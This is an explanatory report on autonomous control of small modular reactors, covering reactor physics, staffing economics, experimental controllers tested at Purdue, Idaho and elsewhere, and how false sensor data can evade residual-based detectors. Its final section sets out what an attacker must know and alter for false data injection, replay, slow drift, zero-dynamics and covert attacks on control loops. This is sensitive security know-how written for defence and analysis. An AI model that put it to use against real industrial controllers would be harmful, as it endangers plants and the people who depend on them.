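# Autonomous control of small modular reactors: detecting tampered sensors and overriding operator commands

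## How is a small reactor controlled, and why run one without operators?

A small modular reactor (SMR) is a nuclear reactor that produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity and is built largely in a factory, then shipped to its site. An SMR below about 10 megawatts is called a microreactor, though the limit varies between sources. *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat, 2020), a Sandia National Laboratories study for the US nuclear regulator, sets it at 10 megawatts of heat. *Licensing Challenges Associated with Autonomous Control* (Belles and Muhlheim, 2018) sets it at 50 megawatts of electricity. Developers aim to sell these reactors to remote towns, mines, military bases and isolated industrial sites, and many want to run them there with few operators or none. How much a machine would have to take over from the operators depends on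 the physics of the core.

### The chain reaction and its time scale

When an atom of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits. This process, called fission, releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these neutrons split more atoms, while others leak out of the core or are absorbed by materials that don't split. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training manual *The Fission Process and Heat Production* defines "criticality" as the point at which each fission leads to exactly one more, so that power stays constant.

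Engineers describe the balance with a multiplication factor k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Reactivity is the distance from balance:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Power holds steady at zero reactivity, rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Control rods, which contain a strong neutron absorber, lower reactivity as they enter the core and raise it as they leave. Many microreactor designs instead use control drums, which are cylinders around the core with absorber on one side. A motor rotates the drums to turn the absorber towards the fuel or away from it.

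None of this would be controllable if all neutrons appeared at the moment of fission. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Fundamentals Handbook, Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory* (1993) explains why in its chapter *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*. Over 99 per cent of neutrons are "prompt", but a very small fraction come later, from the decay of fission products. The chapter's *Prompt And Delayed Neutrons Summary* gives a generation time of about 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and about 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. With the usual delayed fraction for uranium-235, β = 0.0065, the average is

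(1 − β) × 0.00005 + β × 12.5 ≈ 0.08 seconds

If k is 1.001, each generation is 0.1 per cent larger than the last. With prompt neutrons alone, there would be 20,000 generations in a second, and power would multiply several hundred million times. Delayed neutrons raise the average generation time, so there are only about 12 generations in a second and power rises by little more than 1 per cent. A motor and a computer, or a person, can keep up with that. This average applies only while reactivity stays well below β. Above β, prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, so designers limit how much reactivity a rod or drum can add and how fast it can move.

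In a water-cooled reactor, a rise in temperature also pushes power back down, because warmer water is less dense, slows neutrons less well and lets more of them escape. Developers call microreactors "self-regulating" because the designs rely heavily on such effects.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. According to the handbook's *Energy Release From Fission Summary*, about 7 per cent of the energy of each fission is released after the fission. The European Nuclear Society's *residual heat* entry gives the heat in the first seconds after shutdown as about 5 per cent of the earlier power. At that level, a large plant that had been producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce 150 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt microreactor would produce half a megawatt. This decay heat falls quickly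 at first and then slowly, and control rods do not affect it. Cooling therefore has to continue after shutdown, or the fuel may overheat and fail.

### From sensor to control rod

The loop that holds reactor power steady starts at a neutron detector in or beside the core, whose current rises with the number of neutrons. Electronics turn the current into a power reading, y. The controller subtracts the reading from the power that the plant should be producing, the setpoint r, and gets an error e = r − y. From the error it computes a signal for the rod or drum motor, commonly

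u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt

where the first term responds to the error of the moment and the second to an error that persists. The motor moves, the neutron population changes, the temperatures follow more slowly, and the detector measures the result. Similar loops regulate coolant flow and temperature.

The second term keeps the motor moving until the detector reading matches the setpoint. If the detector reads 5 per cent low, the loop settles with the true power about 5 per cent too high, while the display shows zero error.

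Even a small plant has many sensors and actuators, the devices that move something in the plant. *Assessment of Technoeconomic Opportunities in Automation for Nuclear Microreactors* (Naranjo de Candido, Al Rashdan and colleagues, 2024) uses the 6-megawatt research reactor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as a stand-in for a commercial microreactor. That reactor has about 55 actuators and about 250 sensors, of which about 75 are involved in changing power.

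All these loops belong to the control system. The protection system is separate and much simpler. It compares a short list of measurements (neutron flux, temperatures, pressures, flows, ground movement) with fixed limits and trips the reactor when any of them crosses its limit. In the large water-cooled reactors described in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual, a trip inserts the rods fully within two to four seconds. The protection system then starts the equipment that removes the decay heat.

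Naranjo de Candido and colleagues place all the new functions (following demand, monitoring from a distance, predicting maintenance) in the control system or beside it, and leave the protection system unconnected to any outside network. A fault or an intruder in the systems running the new functions should then be unable to disable the reactor trip. In *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory plan for an experimental reactor, Cetiner and Ramuhalli (2019) likewise keep to approved components for safety functions and try newer methods elsewhere. But they also expect highly autonomous designs to interface directly with safety-related systems, so control and protection may be harder to keep separate in practice.

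A trip also does not prevent every kind of harm. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues give the example of a forged demand signal that makes power swing up and down, which wears out components through fatigue. Another false signal could leave a hospital short of electricity. The plant might not cross a safety limit in either case. A trip can itself cause harm by cutting off power to customers who have no other supply.

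### What passive safety buys

A conventional plant removes decay heat with pumps and valves, which need electricity and sometimes people. Fleming and colleagues define a passive safety system as one that needs no external input and relies only on laws of nature, material properties and energy stored within the system. For example, control rods can fall under gravity, and coolant can circulate without a pump because warm coolant rises and cool coolant sinks. Passive cooling is easier in a small reactor because the core produces less decay heat and has more surface area for its volume. In some designs, the heat can leave through the vessel wall to the surrounding air or ground.

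A reactor with passive cooling can stay in a safe state for longer than one with pumped cooling, which needs a person or an automated system to act before the backup power or the water runs out. Fleming and colleagues expect human and automated actions to become a secondary check instead of the main means of keeping the reactor safe. The extra time depends on the design, and passive features alone do not guarantee safety. *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) cites an accident analysis that found weak points in one example design. They concerned the moderator (the material that slows the neutrons), the sodium in the heat pipes (sealed tubes that carry heat out of the core) and the time in which operators could intervene.

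### Automated, autonomous and remote

Reactors have had automatic functions, such as the trip, for decades. *Cybersecurity Considerations of Autonomy in Nuclear Facilities*, by Kim, Lawson-Jenkins and colleagues at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines an automated system as one that follows fixed setpoints or scripts. An autonomous system weighs many inputs, states and trends and chooses its own action, even in situations it wasn't programmed for. By this definition, a reactor that shuts itself down through passive physics is automated, not autonomous, even if it needs little human involvement.

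The same paper reproduces a five-step scale from the Commission's guidance. It begins with manual and shared operation, and the three upper steps correspond roughly to the three positions a human can take:

- Operation by consent: the machine acts when operators direct it to, and they approve its actions. The human is in the loop.
- Operation by exception: the machine runs the plant, while operators approve critical decisions and may intervene. The human is on the loop.
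- Autonomous operation: the machine runs the plant without approval, and people watch and act as a backup where that is feasible and permitted. The human is, for practical purposes, out of the loop.

Kim and colleagues criticize the scale for using "automated" and "autonomous" interchangeably and for giving a whole plant one label, which doesn't show how automation differs between functions. They would rate observing, interpreting, deciding and acting separately. A reactor might collect and interpret its own data without help but still wait for a person before moving a rod. They also warn that as a plant moves up the scale and its automation becomes more reliable, operators lose track of what the plant is doing and become less likely to take over successfully when they must.

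Remote operation and autonomy are separate properties. In remote operation, people monitor or control the reactor from outside the site boundary. If they approve every action, the plant is no more autonomous than one with a control room on site. An autonomous reactor may need no communication link. Belles and Muhlheim consider full autonomy necessary where human interaction is impossible or comes too late, as with a reactor in space. For a remote site on Earth, they think "near-autonomous" control is enough, since a crew can travel there when something needs attention.

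Proposed designs combine autonomous control with remote human control. In the scheme of Culler and colleagues, a remote operator sends commands and software checks them before the reactor carries them out. In the scheme of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, the reactor follows local demand by itself and sends data out over a one-way link. The person monitoring it remotely can only order it to shut down, and a licensed operator has to visit the site to restart it.

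### The economics of an empty control room

The main reason to run a small reactor without operators is the wage bill. A conventional US plant employs 500 to 1,000 people, which it can afford because it sells so much electricity. Small reactors sell much less, and Wood argues in *Autonomous operation of small reactors* that an "economy of automation" has to replace the missing economy of scale. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues set the target at fewer than 1.5 full-time staff per megawatt of electricity, including maintenance and security. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees once shifts, training and leave are counted, which would use up the entire allowance of any reactor smaller than about 3.3 megawatts.

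An estimate for an actual project, the Idaho National Laboratory's MARVEL test reactor, gives a similar impression. Slides on microreactor costs from the laboratory (Abou Jaoude, 2025) list annual operation and maintenance at about $3.9 million, all of it for staff, with labour costs adjusted to industry levels.

Naranjo de Candido and colleagues modelled how far such costs could fall for a single reactor on its own site, in four stages.

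| Staffing model | Full-time staff on site | Full-time staff off site | Cost per year, including added equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First units, with guards | 22 | not counted | $3.93 million |
| Reference case, no guards | 12 | not counted | $2.14 million |
| Sensors replace routine maintenance checks | 5 | not counted | $1.05 million |
| Autonomous operation, remote monitoring | 0 | 0.10 | $0.38 million |

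The last row is 82 per cent below the reference case. For a plant that delivers 2 megawatts of electricity 90 per cent of the time, the first row comes to roughly $250 per megawatt-hour and the last to $24.

These figures come from a model that leaves out repair crews, engineers and managers, and many of its inputs are the authors' own judgement. Within those limits, the result is fairly robust, since the saving is still about 61 per cent if control equipment costs three times as much as assumed. Removing the guards, which has nothing to do with autonomy, saves $1.79 million a year. Replacing routine checks with sensors saves another $1.09 million, and the final step, removing the operators, saves $0.67 million.

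Handling shutdowns, restarts and abnormal readings takes up less than 1 per cent of staff time in the model, so automating this work would save almost nothing. The economic case therefore requires only a reactor that can handle routine operation by itself, which is much less than autonomy as Kim and colleagues define it.

Running without operators also requires a remote monitor who can look after many reactors. The model implies 20 reactors per monitor, a number that the paper presenting it says needs testing in human-performance studies, particularly for when two reactors have problems at once. But if each reactor pays for a twentieth of an employee, and keeping one post permanently staffed takes five employees, each monitor on duty has to cover 100 reactors. Covering only 20 would cost each reactor about $36,000 more a year. That is a small part of the saving, so there is little economic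 reason to have one person monitor 100.

The most likely customers are those who now burn diesel. Culler and colleagues cite research that finds microreactors competitive on isolated grids where fuel costs more than $1.40 a litre. Belles and Muhlheim describe a transportable reactor that arrives fuelled and works for years as a "power battery". A "fission battery" is much the same idea, a reactor that a customer installs, leaves unattended and eventually sends back. The US Army operated eight small reactors between 1954 and 1977, some of them at remote bases in Greenland and Antarctica, but ended the programme because compact plants took too much time and money to develop.

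### When nobody can check a gauge

In the reference case of Naranjo de Candido and colleagues, staff check all 250 sensors several times in every eight-hour shift. At the times assumed in the model, these checks take slightly more than eight hours, or one person's whole shift. Automation removes this work, but it also removes an independent check on the plant. Culler and colleagues list that loss among the perceived risks of remote operation, since a remote operator cannot walk around and verify a measurement in person.

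The controller must then determine for itself whether its sensor readings are correct. A sensor may drift or break, or someone may replace its signal with a false one, and the power loop described above will respond to a wrong reading just as it would to a correct one.

The reactor still needs cooling and control after the controller rejects a bad reading. The controller therefore needs a usable estimate of the plant's condition, calculated from a model and the remaining measurements. This is harder in small cores because, as Cetiner and Ramuhalli note, they have little room for sensors.

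Remote commands are another risk, because an operator relying on a screen hundreds of kilometres away may unknowingly send a wrong one, and an intruder may forge one. Naranjo de Candido and colleagues reduce this risk by allowing the monitoring room to send only one command, a full shutdown. A forged shutdown could still leave a village or a hospital without its main source of power, and the reactor would stay off until a licensed operator travelled there to restart it.

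## How far has autonomous reactor control come?

Most autonomous controllers have so far run only simulated reactors. Researchers at Purdue University have let a self-trained program adjust the power of a real research reactor, but only through an auxiliary rod that changes reactivity slightly. Controllers have handled harder tasks on simulators, such as responding to a failing pump, but with accurate sensors and no time pressure.

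### From diagnosis to action

Many of these controllers repeat the same cycle:

1. Diagnose the state of the plant from the sensor readings, including quantities that no sensor measures.
2. List the actions that the equipment and the safety limits allow.
3. Forecast what the plant would do after each action.
4. Score the forecasts, for example by how far each stays from a safety limit.
5. Carry out the action with the best score, or recommend it to an operator.

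In *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020) describe NAMAC, a system that makes recommendations to operators and has a separate module for each of the first four steps. They call each module a digital twin, a term that usually means a computer model kept in step with a real plant by continuous data exchange. The diagnosis and forecasting modules are small neural networks trained on simulated accidents, and the other two are simple search and ranking procedures.

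Other designs carry out the same steps differently. Lin and colleagues describe an Oak Ridge controller that forecasts with a physical model of the plant combined with fault trees and event trees, diagrams of how failures combine and what can follow from them. A controller for a space reactor keeps recalibrating a statistical model against its measurements. Lin and colleagues preferred neural networks for forecasting because the networks run in real time and can start from any point in an accident. They considered using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to list the possible actions, but had too little data to trust the result. NAMAC instead works through an evenly spaced grid of options.

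In all these designs, an error in the diagnosis affects every later step. Lin and colleagues found that diagnostic errors strongly influenced which action NAMAC selected, so a false sensor reading can produce a bad recommendation even if the other modules work perfectly.

### A failing pump on a simulated reactor

NAMAC was tested on a simulation of the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, in which two main pumps circulate liquid sodium through the core. In the test accident, pump 1 slows to half its normal speed over 50 seconds, so less sodium reaches the fuel and the fuel heats up. NAMAC can speed up pump 2, and it has to decide by how much and at what fuel temperature to begin. If no option keeps the fuel below the safety limit, it should trip the reactor.

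To produce training data, the team simulated this accident 1,024 times with different responses from pump 2. From these runs the diagnosis network learned to estimate the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel, which no sensor measures, from sodium temperatures at three places. The forecasting network learned to predict the highest fuel temperature over the whole 200-second accident from the current estimate, its rate of change and the proposed action. For each action i, NAMAC then computes a safety margin

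Sᵢ = T_limit − T_max,ᵢ

where T_max,ᵢ is the forecast peak, and recommends the action with the largest margin. The team set T_limit at 685 °C by its own judgement.

Ten seconds after the fault began, NAMAC recommended immediately running pump 2 at 150 per cent of normal speed. It forecast that the fuel would peak at 664.1 °C, 20.9 °C below the limit, and the simulated fuel peaked at 655.5 °C. In a second run with no response, the fuel passed the limit and peaked at 698.8 °C less than 54 seconds after the fault began. An operator would therefore have had under 45 seconds to read the recommendation, judge it and act.

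The test conditions were favourable. The same simulator produced the training data and stood in for the plant, so NAMAC was never tested on a plant that differed from its model. The team chose this setup to separate the neural networks' errors from other errors. The team also assumed accurate sensors and paused the simulator while NAMAC computed. Even so, the estimated fuel temperature was wrong by up to 13 °C, more than half the safety margin.

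Lin and colleagues then varied how fast pump 1 slowed down. When the pump slowed at the same rate as in the training data but to a different final speed, NAMAC classified every outcome correctly as safe or unsafe. When the pump slowed more gently, NAMAC made a few errors, including some false alarms. NAMAC was least reliable in the most severe accidents, where the pump slowed faster than in any training run. In those cases it often forecast a safe outcome for an action that led to an unsafe one.

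NAMAC has a safeguard against this, a "discrepancy checker", but the team left it out of these trials. After an action, the checker compares the forecast fuel temperature with a new estimate from current readings, and calls for a trip if they differ too much. Lin and colleagues expect it to catch the false "safe" forecasts. But the new estimate comes from the same diagnosis network and three temperature sensors. If someone fed the sensors' channels values that matched the forecast, the checker would find no discrepancy.

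### A digital reactor and its twin

Purdue University Reactor Number One (PUR-1) is a small research reactor in a pool of water, with 16 fuel elements and three control rods. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* (2025), it dates from 1962 and switched to digital control in 2019. It was then the only facility with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission licence for a fully digital safety and control system. Its controller already handles more than 2,000 parameters in digital form, so the reactor is unusually easy to connect to other software.

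*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that the Purdue team runs alongside the reactor. A one-way link carries measurements out of the reactor's control system, so no command can return through it. The model instead sends its commands to a separate test rig in the reactor pool. The rig uses a motor to move an auxiliary rod containing indium foils. This movement changes reactivity slightly, and the reactor's own neutron detectors detect the effect.

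Theos and colleagues use a classification in which a digital twin exchanges data with the plant in both directions and a "digital shadow" only receives data. By this definition, PUR-1 itself has a digital shadow, and only the auxiliary rod has a twin.

The team compared the model with the reactor over a full operating cycle, in which power twice rose from zero to 10 per cent, then to 65 per cent, and fell back to zero. Predicted and measured power differed by 9.2 per cent on average. Theos and colleagues attribute this mainly to poorly calibrated curves for the effect of each control rod and to errors passed from one part of the model to the next. An error of this size may be acceptable for showing an operator where power is heading, but it is rather large for checking a detector, since a reading that is 5 per cent too low would be off by less than the model's average error.

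Part of the inaccuracy comes from approximations made for speed. A detailed calculation of how neutrons travel through the core took about two hours, and one of heat and water flow took 8.6 hours, so the team trained fast approximations on about 2,500 runs of the neutron calculation. To test both versions, it placed more than 60 gold foils at the edge of the core and measured how radioactive they became. The detailed calculation differed from the measurements by 6.75 per cent on average, and the fast approximation by 17.81 per cent.

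PUR-1's control system works on a one-second cycle, so the model has to take in new data and deliver a result within a second. That is fast enough for small changes in reactivity, such as the earlier example with k = 1.001. All three workflows that the team timed met the limit. Encrypting and transmitting the data takes about 390 milliseconds, which leaves 610 for everything else. The estimates of power and k still fitted into that time. The three-dimensional picture of the neutron distribution sometimes did not, but the delay came from drawing it on the screen, and other programs could have used the result in time. The temperature model needs about 100 seconds, so the operator sees its forecast only after part of the forecast period has passed.

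### A loop that chooses its own actions

In the operating cycle Theos and colleagues report, the model was only advisory, and a person started each forecast before moving a rod. Chatzidakis (2026), who heads the Purdue project, describes a semi-autonomous loop that also chooses the action and follows nearly the same steps as NAMAC.

For the diagnosis, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) identifies whether the reactor is starting up, shutting down or running at constant power. Neural networks reconstruct what the radiation and power readings should be and flag deviations. Fixed rules then limit which control actions the loop may consider. A transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, forecasts the reactor's behaviour after each remaining action. A fuzzy logic system scores the forecasts by degree, so a power level can count as partly acceptable. The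 loop excludes any action whose forecast breaks a safety constraint and carries out the highest-scoring action that remains.

The fixed rules do not depend on the forecast, so a badly wrong forecast can still lead the loop to a poor action, but only one that the rules permit. Chatzidakis lists three kinds of performance test: following a changing power demand, running while someone adds a false offset to a signal, and detecting cyber events. The project also covers a microreactor design called VSLLIM. *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (El-Genk and Schriener, 2026) reports on work on this design at the University of New Mexico.

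*An Overview on Autonomous COntrol for Reactor TechNologies (ACORN)* (Agarwal, 2026) outlines a related controller that Idaho National Laboratory is developing with Purdue and the equipment supplier Curtiss-Wright. It uses model predictive control, in which the controller simulates the next stretch of operation faster than real time, finds the best sequence of moves, makes the first move and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. The Purdue team has built such a controller for its auxiliary rod. The calculation includes limits on reactor power, added reactivity and how fast power may change, so the controller looks only for moves that are predicted to respect them.

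### Adjusting the power from Idaho

In July 2026, researchers from Idaho, Illinois and Purdue reported that they had automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor in Indiana, from Idaho Falls. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a system that included the reactor, supercomputers in Idaho and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The laboratory calls the work the first demonstration of its kind.

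The team began with a digital control loop that calculated the auxiliary rod's movements and sent them to the reactor site. It then handed the adjustments to a reinforcement-learning model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The task was to hold power steady by smoothing out small fluctuations. Nobody on site moved a control rod by hand during the live adjustments.

Idaho National Laboratory does not report how far the rod moved or how much the power changed. It also does not compare the learned controller with the ordinary control loop, so the demonstration does not show that learning improved control. Simple controllers have held power steady for decades. The new elements are the distance and the use of a learned controller on a working reactor.

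The reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout, while the remote system operated alongside them. A wrong command could also do only limited harm, because the auxiliary rod has little effect on reactivity. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but because of them the trial provides little evidence about a controller in charge of the main rods. A commercial microreactor without operators would need such a controller to follow demand. The demonstration covered only a small part of the routine operation on which the economic case depends.

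### Learned controllers in simulation

Reinforcement learning has gone further in simulation. The American Nuclear Society's *NERS publishes report on machine learning and microreactors* describes how University of Michigan researchers used it to control a simulated microreactor with eight control drums. They found advantages in using several learning programs over using one program for all eight drums or a conventional feedback loop. They cautioned that the approach needs extensive validation under more complex and realistic conditions before commercial use. Radaideh, Tunkle and colleagues (2026) give lower operating and maintenance costs as the reason for developing such controllers.

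Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, used a language model instead. Their model is small, with 360 million parameters, and outputs numbers instead of sentences. Each training example contains the starting power, the target power, and a position, time and speed for each of two groups of control rods. The team generated up to 100,000 examples with a simulator of a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type of large reactor. They trained the model first on the rod commands alone, to teach it which commands were physically possible, and then on the power change each command produces. When they skipped the first stage, almost all of the model's commands failed.

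The team then gave the model 2,000 new tasks and let the simulator carry out each command unchanged. The table shows how often the final power came close to the target.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 61.5% |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 100% |

The best model missed the target power by more than 5 per cent only in tasks that asked for a power change of less than 10 per cent. It did so in 14 per cent of those tasks, with an error of at least about half the requested change. Lee and colleagues also report a worst-case error of under 2 per cent for this model, which cannot be right if 53 of the 2,000 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

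A larger limitation is that the model issues one command per task and receives no feedback while the rods move, unlike an ordinary power control loop. Lee and colleagues compared it with two simple formulas that also worked without feedback. The formulas succeeded in 40.7 and 75.8 per cent of tasks, and the team says neither represents the best conventional control. Every task started with the rods in the same positions and the plant in a normal state. The team did not test sensor faults, and presents the model as one possible component within a system of independent checks.

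Language models can also advise operators without controlling anything. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test loop built at Texas A&M University in which electric heaters of up to 15.7 kilowatts replace nuclear fuel. One neural network forecasts the loop's temperatures and the control actions needed to meet demand. Its typical temperature error is 1.42 °C, not much more than the 1 °C uncertainty of the thermocouples that measure the fluid. A separate assistant based on ChatGPT answers questions about the sensor data and recommends actions, while an industrial controller handles the safety interlocks. The loop has real pumps, delays and sensor noise, but no chain reaction, so moving its "control rod" does not change reactivity.

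### Plans for a fully autonomous reactor

The most ambitious project is PROMETHEUS at Idaho National Laboratory. The laboratory's director, John Wagner, told the US House of Representatives in January 2026 that AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate a reactor with minimal human intervention. He promised schedules up to five times faster and savings of several billion dollars. In February the laboratory announced a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, which the trade magazine POWER reported in detail.

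These are aims, and the announcement contained no results from an autonomous reactor. The partners plan to train large models on government supercomputers, speed up existing simulation programs and test on-site computers for real-time operation. They also plan to check the digital twins against data from NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor, and MARVEL, the test reactor whose staffing costs appeared in the first section. According to POWER, MARVEL was expected to connect to the laboratory's small electricity grid in late 2027 or early 2028. The wider Department of Energy programme that includes PROMETHEUS refers to "human-in-the-loop" AI, so it is unclear how much authority the operators would give up.

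Most of this work is American, but Theos and colleagues list a digital twin for nuclear power in space from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China. Its functions are to monitor the reactor, simulate it in detail and identify its state. One of the developers of the language-model controller also works at Hanyang University in South Korea. Theos and colleagues say that most nuclear digital twins are conceptual, fragmented or confined to non-nuclear test rigs, and that only a few have been validated on operating reactors.

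The table below compares the main systems. Researchers have tested two of them under attack, in experiments on false signals that a later section describes.

| System | Simulated or real plant | What it controlled | Who or what could stop it | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAMAC | Simulated sodium-cooled reactor | Speed of one coolant pump | Operator, who may ignore the advice | No; the main test assumed accurate sensors |
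| PUR-1 digital twin | Real research reactor | Nothing in the reported cycle; it can move the auxiliary rod | Operator and the reactor's safety system | Yes, in separate experiments on its signals |
| PUR-1 semi-autonomous loop | Models and operating data from PUR-1 | Choice among rule-limited actions | Fixed rules and safety constraints | Yes, with a false offset |
| July 2026 remote demonstration | Real research reactor | Auxiliary rod, for small power adjustments | The reactor's safety system | None reported |
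| Reinforcement learning for control drums | Simulated microreactor | Eight control drums | Not part of the reported comparison | None reported |
| Language-model controller | Simulated pressurized-water reactor | Two groups of control rods, one command per task | Nothing; the simulator ran each command unchanged | No; sensor faults also untested |
| Texas A&M test loop | Real loop with electric heaters | Forecasts of control actions, and advice to operators | Operator and safety interlocks | None reported |
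| PROMETHEUS | Planned | Planned: reactor operation with minimal human intervention | Not yet settled | Not yet built |

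## Why can false sensor data look normal?

A controller can measure a reactor's power and temperature only through its sensors. It can check a reading only against other readings and a model's prediction, so false data that agree with both will pass. NAMAC's discrepancy checker has this weakness.

### The model and the residual

Control engineers often describe a plant with two equations, which they evaluate at regular time steps k:

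x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C·x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

The state x lists the quantities that matter, such as power, fuel temperature and coolant temperature. The commands u might be rod motor speeds. Matrix A describes how the state changes by itself, B how commands change it, and C how the sensor readings y depend on it. The terms w and v are noise, which includes everything the model leaves out. The last term, a, is the change an attacker makes to the readings, and it is zero when there is no tampering. An attacker may also add b to the commands on their way to the plant, which then receives u + b while the controller records u.

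These equations are linear, so doubling a cause doubles its effect. A reactor is not linear, because a change in reactivity multiplies the existing power, but the equations are a fair approximation for small changes around a steady operating point.

The controller runs the same model in software to predict each reading, ŷ. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

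Noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so the controller raises an alarm only when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold τ. The controller also corrects its estimate of the state by a fraction of the residual. This keeps the model matched to the plant, but it also lets a false reading shift the predictions that the controller uses to test later readings.

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) calls an attack stealthy if the residual stays below the alarm threshold throughout. A stealthy attack succeeds if it drives the plant out of its safe range.

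### Two thermometers and one equation

Suppose that coolant carries 10 megawatts of heat out of a small core, and that the flow absorbs 0.5 megawatts for each degree it warms up. The heat balance is then

10 = 0.5 × (T_out − T_in)

so the coolant must leave the core 20 °C hotter than it entered. The controller checks its two thermometers by computing r = (y_out − y_in) − 20 and raises an alarm if r is more than 2 °C from zero.

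Now a fault in the heat exchanger makes the whole loop 15 °C hotter, and an intruder wants to hide it.

| Situation | Inlet reading | Outlet reading | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 280 °C | 300 °C | 0 |
| Loop 15 °C hotter, true readings | 295 °C | 315 °C | 0 |
| Loop 15 °C hotter, outlet reading altered | 295 °C | 300 °C | −15 °C |
| Loop 15 °C hotter, both readings altered | 280 °C | 300 °C | 0 |

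Altering only one reading violates the heat balance, but lowering both by 15 °C does not. The residual is also zero in the second row, where the plant is overheating, because the heat balance only tests whether the readings are consistent with each other. A simple temperature limit would detect that overheating, but neither check would work in the last row.

Accounting for more of the reactor's physics makes tampering harder to hide. In a water-cooled reactor, hotter coolant lowers reactivity, so the controller has to withdraw the rods a little to hold power at 10 megawatts. The rods would then be farther out than they should be for a loop at 280 °C, so the intruder would have to falsify their position too.

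### False data that fit the model

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. They considered a grid at a single moment, with m meter readings and n unknown state variables. The control centre calculates the state x̂ that best fits the readings and checks the residual y − C·x̂. If an attacker adds a = C·d to the readings, for any error d, the best fit moves to x̂ + d, and

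(y + C·d) − C·(x̂ + d) = y − C·x̂

The residual is unchanged, so lowering the threshold does not help. In the thermometer example, n is 1, C contributes equally to both readings, and d is −15 °C.

The attacker has to know C and control every sensor that the chosen error would affect. Extra sensors raise that number only to a limited extent. Liu and colleagues showed that a hidden error always exists once the attacker controls m − n + 1 meters, which is both meters in the two-thermometer example. Fewer are often enough, since each state variable affects only some of the meters. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, 10 were usually enough to impose a chosen error on one chosen variable. At the weakest point of the test grids, 4 were enough to introduce some error. An attacker with a random set of meters needed 30 to 70 per cent of the total for a reasonable chance of success.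 A defender therefore gains more from protecting carefully chosen sensors than from adding sensors at arbitrary points.

Liu and colleagues call these strong requirements because grid companies usually keep the configuration secret. Their simplified linear model of the grid is static, whereas false readings from a reactor must also be consistent from one second to the next, with temperatures that change no faster than the metal and coolant allow.

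### What the attacker must know, read and alter

Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the system, ability to read its data, and ability to disrupt it. The table compares the main types of stealthy attack on these three attributes.

| Attack | Must know | Must read | Must alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent false data | How the state appears in the sensors | Nothing | Every sensor that the chosen error affects |
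| Replay | Nothing, if it covers all sensors | The readings to be replayed | The same readings, and the plant itself |
| Slow drift | How a constant error affects plant and residual in the long run | Nothing | Some readings or commands |
| Zero-dynamics | The exact plant model | Nothing | Commands |
| Covert | Plant, controller and detector in full | All readings and commands | All readings and commands |

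The team staged several of these attacks on a laboratory rig with four water tanks, two pumps and two level sensors, controlled over a wireless network. In the replay test, the attacker began replaying old readings from one sensor, then drained a tank and continued the replay until the water had returned to its normal level. The residual never reached the threshold. The other sensor was still reporting true values, so the attacker had to know enough about the plumbing to choose a tank whose draining would not show up in that sensor's readings.

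A slow drift escapes detection because the model keeps correcting its estimate to match the plant's readings. At each time step, the estimate absorbs part of the false change, so only the remainder appears in the residual. On the rig, a gradually growing error in one command and one reading made a tank overflow after about 155 seconds without triggering an alarm. In a reactor, an attacker might not need to alter any commands, because the ordinary power control loop would follow a drifting reading.

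Teixeira and colleagues also calculated how much harm a constant hidden error can do:

largest displacement of the plant = √λ · δ

Here δ is the margin between normal noise and the alarm threshold, and λ depends on the plant, the controller and the detector. A designer can calculate the worst hidden displacement before building anything. Halving δ halves this displacement but causes more false alarms. The displacement has no upper limit if some error can move the plant without changing the residual. If the model is inaccurate, as PUR-1's digital twin is, the designer has to choose a large δ.

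Zero-dynamics attacks exploit plants in which certain commands can keep growing while their effects cancel out at the sensors. On the rig, such an attack emptied a tank in about 25 seconds. An empty tank no longer follows the linear model, so the residual crossed the threshold shortly afterwards and raised the alarm, too late to keep the tank from emptying.

A covert attack goes furthest. The attacker adds b to the commands and uses a copy of the model to calculate the resulting change in the state, s:

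s(k+1) = A·s(k) + B·b(k)

This change would alter the readings by C·s(k), so the attacker cancels it by setting a(k) = −C·s(k). The controller then receives the same readings it would have received without the attack, so checking them against the commands it sent cannot reveal the attack. The cancellation is exact only if the attacker's copy is exact. In a reactor, the error of a linear copy grows as the plant moves away from its operating point, so a large covert attack is harder to hide than a small one.

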